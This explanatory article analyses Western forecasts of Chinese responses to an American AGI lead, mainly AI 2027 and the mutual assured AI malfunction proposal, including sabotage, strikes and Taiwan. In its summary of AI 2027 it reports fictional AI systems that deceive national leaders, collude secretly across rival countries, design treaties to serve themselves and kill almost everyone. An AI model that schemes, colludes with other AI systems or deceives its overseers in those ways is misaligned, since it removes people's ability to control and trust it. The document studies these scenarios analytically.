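# How Western scenarios of an American AGI lead depict Chinese sabotage, strikes and moves on Taiwan

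## What a preventive attack is and how to read the risk a scenario assumes

Western researchers, forecasters and former officials have imagined the United States close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before any other country, and asked how the Chinese government would respond. In some of their publications, Beijing sabotages American data centers, fires missiles at them or moves against Taiwan, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. In others, it steals the technology, negotiates, or lets the Americans go first and copies them. Two of the best-known examples, both from 2025, are AI 2027, a month-by-month forecast, and mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence proposal in which rivals sabotage any bid for dominance. Such depictions rest on an often unstated assumption about how much risk of war China's leaders would accept to stop an American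 project.

### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all of those tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it may be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon objects that phrases like these are closer to placeholders than to definitions, since nobody can yet conceive of what they name.

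A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no rival could resist the state that holds it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that the holder could keep the position indefinitely. Once AI systems do much of the work of building better ones, each generation may speed up the next (an "intelligence explosion"), and a small lead could become decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought a lead of mere months might be enough (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

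Others doubt that a lead in AI would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that the leading state would not necessarily gain one if AI spread gradually through economies, as Industrial Revolution technologies did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that a very advanced system might dominate a country with today's AI but not one whose AI is only slightly behind. Patell and Guest also think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, because the state holding it would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below disastrous levels.

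An attack could come even if the doubters are right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that deterrence depends less on how close AGI really is than on how close decision-makers believe it is.

### Preventive attack, pre-emptive attack and espionage

A preventive attack uses force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. A pre-emptive attack uses force because the attacker believes an enemy attack is imminent. Mueller, Castillo and colleagues (2006), in *Striking First*, a study from the American research organization RAND, describe pre-emption as a wish to strike first rather than second, and prevention as a wish to fight sooner rather than later. Their model case of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. Their examples of prevention are Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear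 facility in Iraq and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. International law accepts truly pre-emptive attacks as self-defense but usually rejects preventive ones.

Writers on AI often blur "pre-emptive" and "preventive". The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* warns of "pre-emptive war" in the years before one state develops superintelligence. The stricter term would be "preventive war", because training a model in a data center is not an imminent attack.

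In his 2025 chapter, Mueller deliberately defines a preventive attack on AI broadly. The targets he lists include laboratories, chip foundries, data centers, power supplies, the models themselves, and the people who build or finance them. The means include missile strikes, cyberattacks, assassination, and sabotage so subtle that the victim might not notice it. Motive still matters. If China and the United States went to war over Taiwan for long-standing reasons, either might attack the other's AI sector to weaken it, but Mueller does not count that as a war caused by AI.

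Espionage copies a rival's work without stopping its project. It suits what Mueller calls a "fast follower", a state content to let the Americans reach AGI first because it expects to put the technology to better use soon afterwards. For such a state, a preventive attack could be counterproductive because it would wreck the research its spies were collecting. The same intrusion can be used for both spying and sabotage. Patell and Guest discuss a switch that could cut the power to American military data centers. They say something like it may already exist in the access gained by Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American agencies link to the Chinese state and have found inside critical infrastructure.

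### The commitment problem

War between rational governments is a puzzle because it destroys things that both sides value. They could in principle avoid this destruction by agreeing beforehand to the division that fighting would produce. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two reasons why they might fail to agree. Each side has private information about its strength and resolve and a motive to misrepresent it. A state may also be unable to commit itself to keeping a bargain, which is called the commitment problem.

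Preventive war belongs under the second heading. A rising state would like to promise a declining one that it will not press its advantage once it is stronger. No court or police force has the authority over states to enforce that promise. The rising state will gain by breaking it once it is stronger, and the declining state can foresee this.

Fearon's model can be illustrated with invented numbers. Two states divide something worth 1 unit a year, and each values next year's unit at 0.9 of this year's, so holding all of it forever is worth 10. War would inflict losses of 2 on the declining state. It has an even chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 5 − 2 = 3. Suppose its chance falls to 30% next year. Fighting would then be worth only 1, so the rising state could demand nine-tenths of each year's unit from then on. The rising state's best peace offer is everything this year and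 a tenth each year afterwards, which is worth 1.9 to the declining state. Because that is less than 3, the declining state attacks now. If its chance fell only to 45%, the best peace offer would be worth 3.25, and it would not attack. In this model, the declining state attacks when the expected shift in power is large enough relative to its losses from war.

In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. It does not expect an invasion, and the example does not require hatred or mistaken estimates. This fits the AGI case better than *Striking First*, where the feared event is an enemy attack, because a superintelligent rival might dictate terms without attacking. Powell (2006) later argued that Fearon's several kinds of commitment problem, including pre-emptive attack, share one basic mechanism.

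Fearon saw that a rising state can sometimes remove the reason to attack it by handing over or limiting the sources of its new strength. Promises are a weaker remedy. In Patell and Guest's simplest game, an aggressive government keeps its word only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from dominance, and with a decisive strategic advantage that gain could be immense. They also drop Fearon's assumption that motives stay fixed. Officials and their aims change, so Beijing can learn little from a sincere American pledge today about the people who would hold power later.

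### A decision rule

The commitment problem explains why a declining state might attack. To judge how bold a particular scenario makes China, it helps to write the choice down. Let p be the chance that waiting ends in China's subjugation, and D the size of that loss. Waiting then costs p × D on average. Let q be the chance that an attack averts the subjugation, w the chance that the attack brings on a major war, and W the cost of such a war. An attack leaves a remaining danger of p × (1 − q) × D and adds w × W. Beijing therefore does better to attack when

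p × q × D > w × W

Suppose p = 0.3, q = 0.5, D = 100 and W = 80, so that a major war is nearly as bad as subjugation. The left side is then 15, and attacking is worthwhile as long as w is below 15/80, or about 19%. Raising p to 0.7 with the other values unchanged increases the left side to 35 and the threshold for w to about 44%. The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them for the Chinese leadership.

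The break-even w is Beijing's risk tolerance, meaning the highest probability of major war its leaders would accept to stop the rival's project. In the example it more than doubled because the leaders became more afraid of waiting, though they dread war as much as before. A writer can reach the same 44% with p back at 0.3 by lowering how bad the leaders consider war from 80 to about 34. A reader could not tell the two cases apart from the plot alone. Checking the first would take evidence of what Chinese officials believe about AGI, while checking the second would take evidence of how they weigh war.

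A high p is a demanding assumption. Patell and Guest list three things a rival may be unsure of: that a decisive strategic advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten the rival's survival. All three have to be true. If Beijing gave each a two-in-three chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, p would be about 0.3. For p to reach 0.7, Beijing would have to be almost 90% sure of each. The rival might also expect any American advantage to be temporary, which would lower D.

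Patell and Guest derive a similar threshold in an appendix. In their model, the rival refrains from war only if p ≤ c/V, where c is the loss from the conflict and V the loss from domination. This is the same rule, simplified by assuming that the attack always works and always leads to war. With the figures above (c = 80, V = 100), the rival would attack only if it were more than 80% sure of being subjugated. If the attack had only an even chance of working but still made war certain, no value of p would justify it.

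Suppose covert sabotage carries only a 5% chance of war. With p at 0.3, it is worthwhile if it has more than about a 13% chance of averting the loss. China may therefore be quite cautious in a scenario where it tampers with a data center's power supplies, but it has accepted far worse odds if it fires missiles at the same data center.

The rule leaves out a good deal:

- **Uncertainty.** Leaders would be guessing at p, q and w. *Striking First* separates poor intelligence about an adversary's plans from a future that is still open, and finds that the open future weighs more heavily in preventive cases.
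- **Factions.** "Beijing" is one mind in the formula. In a real government the officials who fear American AI most may not be the ones who would have to fight the war.
- **Delay.** The rule treats an attack as a success or a failure, but many attacks would only buy months. Their worth depends on what China could do with the time, and waiting has a value too if it brings better information.
- **Attribution.** An attacker who expects to stay hidden will put w low. Mueller observes that attacks small enough to conceal may also do less damage, so a low w tends to come with a low q.

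The formula also compares attacking only with waiting, though China could also bargain, steal or speed up its own work. Even a fuller formula would not predict a particular war. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compared explaining any single war to explaining why a coin toss came up heads.

### Asserted, argued, tested

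An assumption about China's tolerance for war can have three grades of support. It is *asserted* when the author states it without reasons, for instance by including a missile strike without explaining why China would risk war. It is *argued* when the author derives it from stated premises, and *tested* when someone has checked it against evidence, a model or a game.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a clear example of the middle grade. They reason that advanced AI confers power, that a state which sees a rival's decisive advantage coming has very strong incentives to stop it, and that in a race we should therefore expect states to consider both sabotage and kinetic attacks. In terms of the rule, this reasoning depends only on p and D and leaves out the cost of war. A year later, writing with Rendall, they included that cost and became more hesitant. They find it hard to imagine China or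 the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they allow that either might risk nuclear war, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the other side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Testing is harder because history offers no close match. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* (2025) notes that great powers have not fought one another directly since 1945. The cases in *Striking First* show that American leaders occasionally considered preventive attacks, including one on China, but almost never launched them. However, the decisions it examines are mostly American and Israeli, and none is Chinese. Models and games also have limits. If the modeler enters China's tolerance for war as a number, running the model shows what follows from that number but doesn't test whether the number is right.

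The most common way to fill this gap is mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a foreign government reasons as the author does. An author convinced that superintelligence means permanent dominance portrays Chinese leaders as convinced too, which raises p without any evidence from China. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, and that China does not yet appear determined to race for it. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control an AGI built by a private American company.

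The opposite error is also possible. Americans who see Google DeepMind as a private firm might expect Beijing to see it the same way, but research that Patell and Guest cite found Chinese military researchers treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Assuming shared logic is sometimes reasonable, though. Fearon's argument applies to any government in the declining state's position, whatever its culture or ideology, so an author has some license to use the same inequality for Beijing as for Washington. But the author needs evidence about China to choose the values of p, q, D, w and W.

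## AI 2027: theft, debate over Taiwan, and plans for strikes

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines a race between two fictional companies: OpenBrain, the leading American AI developer, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, a blogger, turned the team's material into a readable story. It was published in April 2025 and follows a single plot up to October 2027, then splits into two endings. The Irish Examiner, in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* (2026), reported that the American vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to it in an interview in May 2025. The article also quoted Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience, calling it a "work of fiction".

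China launches no military attack on the United States or Taiwan in either ending of AI 2027. It spies, steals, spreads propaganda, bargains and makes threats. The White House, however, asks for a plan to bomb Chinese data centers.

### The theft of Agent-2

In mid-2026, American export controls have left China with about 12% of the world's AI computing power and domestic chips about three years behind the best. DeepCent's models trail OpenBrain's by about six months. The General Secretary of the Communist Party distrusts software companies, but hawks in the Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI. He starts to nationalize Chinese AI research and sends more than 80% of new chips to a huge data center at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

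Other Party members discuss "extreme measures" against the West's advantage in chips. AI 2027 presents a blockade of Taiwan and a full invasion as two short questions, which it leaves unanswered before turning to espionage.

China's intelligence agencies want OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. They suspect that they can steal weights only once, because OpenBrain will tighten its security afterwards. China's leaders must therefore decide whether to steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk being unable to steal it. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe this dilemma in more detail than any other Chinese decision in the story, and the danger of war is not among the considerations.

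By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic research. China's leaders wait until February, when Chinese spies and hackers steal the model. OpenBrain notices the theft, and the American president retaliates with cyberattacks intended to sabotage DeepCent. These attacks are the first sabotage in the story. They do no serious immediate damage because China has already cut the Tianwan site off from outside networks. Both governments then move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious, while DeepCent starts using the stolen model.

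At this point in AI 2027, China's leaders have accepted the risk of a military crisis to speed up their own project, not to stop OpenBrain's.

### Hawks and doves in August 2027

By August 2027 both governments believe that an intelligence explosion has begun. The table shows why China is alarmed. The research multiplier measures how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress, so at 25× a project makes as much of that progress in one week as it would in 25 weeks without AI.

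| Date | AI compute | Research multiplier | DeepCent's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China 12% of world total | not given for this date | 6 months behind |
| August 2027 | China 10%, OpenBrain 20%, all US companies 70% | DeepCent 10×, OpenBrain 25× | 2 months behind |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | OpenBrain 50%, five times DeepCent's share | not given for DeepCent | roughly level |
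| February 2028, slowdown ending | OpenBrain keeps its large advantage | DeepCent 150×, OpenBrain 200× | close behind |

If DeepCent's two-month lag means it stands where OpenBrain stood two months earlier, the gap amounts to between 20 and 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, because OpenBrain has since worked at between 10 and 25 times the unaided pace. New American export restrictions will probably widen the gap. China has also just lost its last spy inside OpenBrain, so it can no longer count on stolen secrets to keep up.

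Chinese officials disagree about what to do. The doves want to try harder to steal the weights, perhaps by getting someone physically inside a data center. The hawks want action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC still produces more than 80% of America's AI chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not specify what "action" means or how likely it would be to start a war. The leaders adopt neither course. Because they fear losing the race, they would welcome an arms control treaty, but their overtures to American diplomats lead nowhere.

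By this point, the hawks' proposal has a low q in the decision rule because it has little chance of averting an American victory. Losing TSMC would cut off new chips, but American companies already hold 70% of the world's compute, and OpenBrain builds its next two generations of AI within three months. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a reader's alternative version of the story, TSMC has been lost and both countries expect to need more than four years to build new foundries, but OpenBrain still has the largest computing cluster. China would gain time to catch up, but not the lead. A blockade in mid-2026, when the Party members first raised the idea, would have had longer to take effect.

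The White House draws up a plan to take data centers from OpenBrain's domestic competitors, which would raise the company's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. As a final option, it asks the Pentagon to plan kinetic attacks on Chinese data centers. In October, opponents of a slowdown argue that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down, unless it sabotaged DeepCent, probably with kinetic strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely to those present.

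The story contains no matching Chinese plan to strike American data centers. Geography might explain the difference. China has put more than half of its compute at Tianwan, while OpenBrain's campuses are spread across the United States, so one successful strike would do far more damage to DeepCent than to OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not offer this explanation, but they do mention that centralization exposes DeepCent to a single point of failure.

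### What Beijing does in the two endings

In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest system, may be working against its makers. China joins several other governments in demanding a pause, while Chinese and Russian propaganda bots feed American hostility to AI. A committee of officials and company executives then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the "race" ending, or to slow down and reassess in the "slowdown" ending.

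In the race ending, DeepCent is three months behind by November 2027. The General Secretary understands that advanced AI could let the United States easily bring about regime change in China. Chinese safety researchers have also frightened him with evidence that the systems may escape human control. He offers the Americans "unprecedented concessions", which the story does not describe, in exchange for a treaty to pause development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why the country should stop when it is winning, and he turns the offer down.

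China does not respond with force. During 2028 each country's AI persuades its own military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm themselves rapidly. In 2029 the two countries agree to end the buildup, but their AI systems have designed the agreement to serve themselves. The joint AI that results kills almost everyone in 2030.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gives up its lead by returning to a less capable model that its researchers can understand. To make up for this, the American government consolidates the industry and gives the company five times DeepCent's compute. Chinese leaders now fear that the United States will build an insurmountable lead. They want an agreement that both countries will slow down, and they consider going to war if they cannot get one. Kokotajlo and colleagues add, in a single sentence, that China was preparing to invade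 Taiwan anyway.

Diplomats consider war, a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but the two governments choose none of them. Meanwhile, each side hacks and sabotages the other's AI project with partial success. The story mentions Chinese sabotage of American AI only here, in a footnote. American cyberattacks, and the precautions DeepCent has to take against them, slow Chinese progress by about 25% and later by 40%. OpenBrain suffers less. Neither government treats the sabotage as a reason for war.

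In February 2028 the American president asks OpenBrain's latest system, Safer-3, for advice. It warns him that an all-out race could lead China to start a war, possibly a nuclear one, and that China is already making vague threats to do so. He decides to race anyway, reasoning that China might not fight and that the two countries could probably make a deal before a war became nuclear.

The gamble succeeds. In July 2028, DeepCent's AI, which has no loyalty to China, secretly makes a deal with its American counterpart. Chinese leaders see only a decoy treaty that appears to give them nearly everything they want, and sign it. Around 2030, their AI systems sabotage the Party's attempt to suppress pro-democracy protests. A bloodless coup and elections follow, and a world government emerges under obvious American control.

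China's leaders were therefore right to be afraid, and they lose power without having fought. If they had foreseen this and put p, the chance that waiting ends in subjugation, at 100%, attacking would have made sense at any risk of war below about 62%, given the illustrative values used earlier (an even chance that an attack works, and a war four-fifths as bad as subjugation). They hold back in the summer of 2028 because their AI has deceived them, but AI 2027 does not explain why they held back during the preceding half-year, when they were considering war and issuing threats. They might have dreaded war, doubted that an attack would work, or still hoped for a treaty. The race ending also does not explain why they hold back after the president rejects the General Secretary's offer.

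### Alexander on strikes, Aschenbrenner on theft

Scott Alexander takes the possibility of a Chinese attack further in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), a blog post whose opinions he describes as his own and not necessarily the team's. He first argues that if Russia had learned that America would have the nuclear bomb next year and Russia would not, it could have surrendered or tried "some desperate gambit" to destroy the American program. He adds that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, before it had a bomb. Alexander is glad the United States did not attack, but thinks the logic was sound.

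He then applies the same logic to superintelligence. If everybody understood the stakes in advance and the United States were three months ahead, China might have to choose between giving up and doing something dramatic. His tentative example is "kinetic strikes on US data centers". He thinks the same pressure could, in the best case, produce a peaceful international project.

Alexander gives no probability for such strikes, and he argues his point without testing it. He also covers only one side of the decision rule, since he explains why losing the race would be terrible for China but doesn't discuss how the United States would respond to missile strikes on its territory.

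Alexander's historical example also supports the opposite conclusion. The Soviet Union stole secrets from the American nuclear program and tested its own bomb in 1949, without surrendering or attacking the program. The Chinese leaders in *AI 2027* behave much more like those Soviet leaders than like the leaders in Alexander's thought experiment. In the race ending, they are exactly three months behind and respond by offering a treaty.

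Theft was also the main Chinese threat in an important forerunner, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He wrote that American laboratories were handing the key secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter", and in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* that China was still in the race. His chapter summaries present China as a thief and a competitor rather than a saboteur. *AI 2027* links to his chapter on laboratory security when it introduces the Chinese spies inside OpenBrain.

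### What supports this picture of China

According to its introduction, *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of wargame, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI governance and AI technology. The introduction does not mention specialists in Chinese politics or military strategy, or give results from the exercises, such as how often the players acting for China chose war. The exercises may have shaped the authors' judgment, but without the results, outsiders cannot use them to test China's risk tolerance.

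The theft is the best-supported Chinese action in the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues back it with a separate forecast of security at AI companies, a RAND scale of security levels, press reports about Chinese espionage and an appendix on how the operation might unfold. They also use a compute forecast to support the figures that give China its motive. The theft is therefore a reasoned prediction, but the reasoning covers what China could do and would gain, with little on how much danger its leaders would accept.

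The Taiwan passages have no such backing. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention a blockade or invasion in mid-2026, "action" in August 2027 and preparations for an invasion in December 2027, but cite no evidence there that Chinese leaders would connect an attack on Taiwan with AGI. A footnote to the line about China considering war to bring about a slowdown cites the paper that proposed MAIM, for the idea that the logic of nuclear deterrence also applies to some extent to AGI. The footnote therefore offers a theory of how rival states would behave rather than evidence about Beijing.

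China's restraint is also better supported as a forecast in the race ending than in the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next and choosing what seemed most plausible to them, so the absence of a Chinese attack there is part of their forecast. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards because they wanted a more hopeful outcome, in which humans stay in control. A major war could easily have spoiled that outcome, so the peace in this ending is weaker evidence of what they expected China to do.

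AI 2027 describes its forecast through 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, and nearly all of China's hostile acts come later. It says that its account of October 2027 onward involves guessing at the strategies of AI systems more capable than the best humans, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

### The scenario's 2026 and the real one

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, compared the scenario's mid-2026 chapter with events in August 2026. They judged that the chapter's central development, China's leaders "waking up" to AGI, had not yet happened. They thought they would probably have heard if the Party had merged the country's AI projects and given high priority to acquiring compute, but said they were not China experts.

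Their technical predictions were more accurate. They found the six-month Chinese lag about right. One index of model capabilities suggested a gap of only four months, but they suspected the true gap was larger, because a four-month gap would have meant that China already had a model comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which they doubted. They had little data on China's share of the world's AI compute, but their estimate of 12% still seemed reasonable to them. They were less satisfied with their security prediction. In the story, OpenBrain can keep out criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees by mid-2026, but they did not think that OpenAI or Anthropic had reached that level.

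The private talk of a blockade cannot be checked in the same way, since it could have happened without anyone outside the Party knowing. China had not blockaded or invaded Taiwan by early December 2026, but AI 2027 did not predict that it would. In the scenario, the theft of Agent-2 does not happen until February 2027.

The scenario's dates have also moved. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) records that three of the scenario's forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, and that two of them, Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved theirs earlier again in early 2026. In February, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put real progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the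 rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027. The August estimate was 70–90%, but it used a somewhat different set of predictions.

If events moved at 75% of the scenario's pace from April 2025, the theft would happen in about September 2027 and the debate between hawks and doves in about May 2028. These dates assume that Chinese politics would be delayed by the same proportion as the technology. There is a reason to doubt this, because the models have advanced roughly on schedule without the political "wake-up" that the scenario expected to accompany them.

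The group has not published a revised probability of a Chinese attack with these new dates. Its later publications include *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), which proposes a policy rather than updating the earlier scenario. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead clarified that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government intervention to slow it down. Successful sabotage, a missile strike or a war over Taiwan would also slow it down, so the current dates apply only if China does not manage to interrupt the American project.

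## Mutual assured AI malfunction: the claim that rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the footnote to the passage where Chinese leaders consider war cites *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes a national strategy and is best known for its claim that any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance will provoke sabotage by its rivals. They named this condition mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

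### Why a rival would attack

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect superintelligence to yield "superweapons", and compare a state that alone possesses it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the paper's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) emphasize how quickly such a state could invent and field new weapons more than any single weapon. They think the state might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Because of the commitment problem, its rivals could not rely on its promises of good behavior.

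An American superintelligence would endanger China even if the Americans lost control of it, because it would then threaten everyone instead of letting them dominate China. This added danger raises p in the decision rule. Suppose China's leaders see a 30% chance of subjugation and a further 10% chance that an American AI escapes control with equally bad results. With the other values used earlier, the highest risk of war worth accepting rises from about 19% to 25%. However, sabotage would remove the extra danger only if nobody else, including China's own developers, later caused the same disaster.

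They think the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that one country would pull far ahead, because China is only about six months behind and could probably steal a model if it wanted one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an enormous one. In the scenario *AI 2027*, for example, DeepCent's two-month lag amounts to years of ordinary research. Their reply doesn't address theft, however, which is how DeepCent stays that close.

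The last step in the argument is that sabotage would be easy. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers that are too large and too hot to hide underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories have lax security and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting the data centers, laboratories and chip supply would take time and money away from the race.

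Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that no power would dare to seek a monopoly. In their abstract they write that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers, but elsewhere in the paper they write more cautiously that the world is already approaching a dynamic similar to MAD.

### The ladder of attacks

The paper arranges the possible attacks in an escalation ladder, from mild to extreme:

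1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with training so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks, for example on a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. Kinetic strikes on data centers.
5. Broader hostilities, including threats against targets unconnected with AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think kinetic strikes would probably be unnecessary. An escalation ladder gives the victim chances to back down before the worst happens. David Abecassis observes in *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that it also helps an attacker who does not know whether the milder measures will work. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, but Abecassis was writing for himself.

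The risk of war that China could sensibly accept depends heavily on the kind of attack. Suppose China faces a 30% chance of subjugation if it does nothing, and a major war would be four-fifths as bad as subjugation. Covert tampering with only a 10% chance of preventing subjugation would be worthwhile only if the chance of war were below about 4%. Missile strikes with a 60% chance of success would justify a risk of up to 22.5%. But if Beijing thought missiles had an even chance of starting a major war, it would have to put the chance of subjugation at two-thirds or more to justify firing them.

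Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not assign probabilities to the attacks. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney later restated their argument as separate claims and estimated the probability of each.

### A prediction and a recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper does not make clear whether it describes how the world will work or how it ought to work, and they treat it as a description. A defender of the paper, commenting under their article, concedes that it could have been clearer. In the commenter's reading, the paper claims that large AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage and that rivals have a motive to attack them. It also recommends that governments keep these projects vulnerable, even as technology makes them easier to hide or protect.

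Under the strategy, governments should tell one another which AI projects they would find intolerable, agree on an escalation ladder, develop ways to disable AI projects, and build data centers far from cities so that an attack would not kill civilians. They should also accept inspections and avoid protecting their projects in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the arrangement would hold for some years, until states could move to a more stable one based on verification. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's advocacy arm, has urged policymakers to carry out the strategy.

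The recommendation can hold even if sabotage is unlikely. An American president might sensibly negotiate over a 10% chance of Chinese missile strikes. But the paper moves between the claim that rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance and the much weaker claim that they might, and that it would be terrible if they did.

If MAIM already described the world in 2025, some sign of it should have been visible. Abecassis asked that April why nobody was yet seeing threats or sabotage against AI projects, apart from export controls. Perhaps no project had come close enough to superintelligence to provoke an attack, or covert sabotage had happened and stayed secret. Successful deterrence could also explain the lack of visible signs, but it is hard to argue that the threat was restraining American companies. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most frontier companies were planning for a recursion, which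 is supposed to provoke an attack.

### What the argument says about Beijing

*Superintelligence Strategy* mostly discusses "states", "rivals" and "superpowers". Wildeford and Delaney say they assigned the roles themselves, with the United States in the lead and China as the potential saboteur, to make the argument easier to follow. Readers therefore mostly infer China's willingness to risk war from claims about states in general. The table lists the claims in the paper and the reply that bear most directly on that willingness.

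| Claim | Where it appears | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI and will disable threatening projects | *Superintelligence Strategy* | General logic: states protect their survival |
| A state that seeks a monopoly and risks losing control must expect rivals to attack before it finishes | *Superintelligence Strategy* | The same logic |
| If milder measures fail, some leaders may contemplate strikes on data centers | *Superintelligence Strategy* | General logic: domination or destruction would be worse |
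| No power will dare to grab for a monopoly | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Nuclear analogy |
| Chinese analysts are as alert to the importance of AI as American ones | Hendrycks and Khoja | Inference from American analysts |
| Intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy and prepare attacks | Hendrycks and Khoja | General logic: it is their job |
| States will come to accept sabotage of AI projects as self-defense | Hendrycks and Khoja | Nuclear analogy: MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930 |
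| Countries with weak AI programs might prefer preventive war if sabotage and theft fail | Hendrycks and Khoja | General logic, with Russia as the example |
| MAIM resembles American action against Iran's nuclear program | Hendrycks and Khoja | A precedent with the United States as the attacker |

None of these claims refers to a specific Chinese official, document or strategist. Hendrycks and Schmidt also drew on the Cold War when they presented the argument to a wider public in TIME. Their article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, opens with America's four-year nuclear monopoly and the balance of terror that followed.

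General logic explains why any government, including China's, would want to stop a rival's superintelligence, but it gives very little indication of what that government would risk to do so. The same is true of the only claim in the table that mentions the Chinese. Hendrycks and Khoja write that "we should assume" the Chinese are alert to the stakes, which is openly mirror-imaging. Even if they are right, an analyst in Beijing could fully understand the stakes and still recommend stealing the model rather than sabotaging it.

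The Iranian precedent is an even weaker guide to China. Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not threaten the American homeland with destruction, so W, the harm the attacker risked from a war, was far smaller. A closer parallel would be a country attacking the most valued project of a stronger, nuclear-armed rival.

The paper's account of China's motive is thus argued, while its assumption about China's tolerance for war is asserted.

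### Whether sabotage would work

Abecassis divides the credibility of a threat into capability, the technical means to carry it out, and will, the resolve to do so despite the consequences for oneself. Most published objections to MAIM concern capability.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made several of these objections in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary that RAND published within weeks of the paper. According to a later summary by Mazarr, they argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The leading state might also reach superintelligence before the attack and use it to prevent the attack.

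Abecassis thinks that sabotage would delay a project but not end it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could go back to an earlier saved version. He notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware is spread among operators and comes in different designs, and a company under attack can turn off the power.

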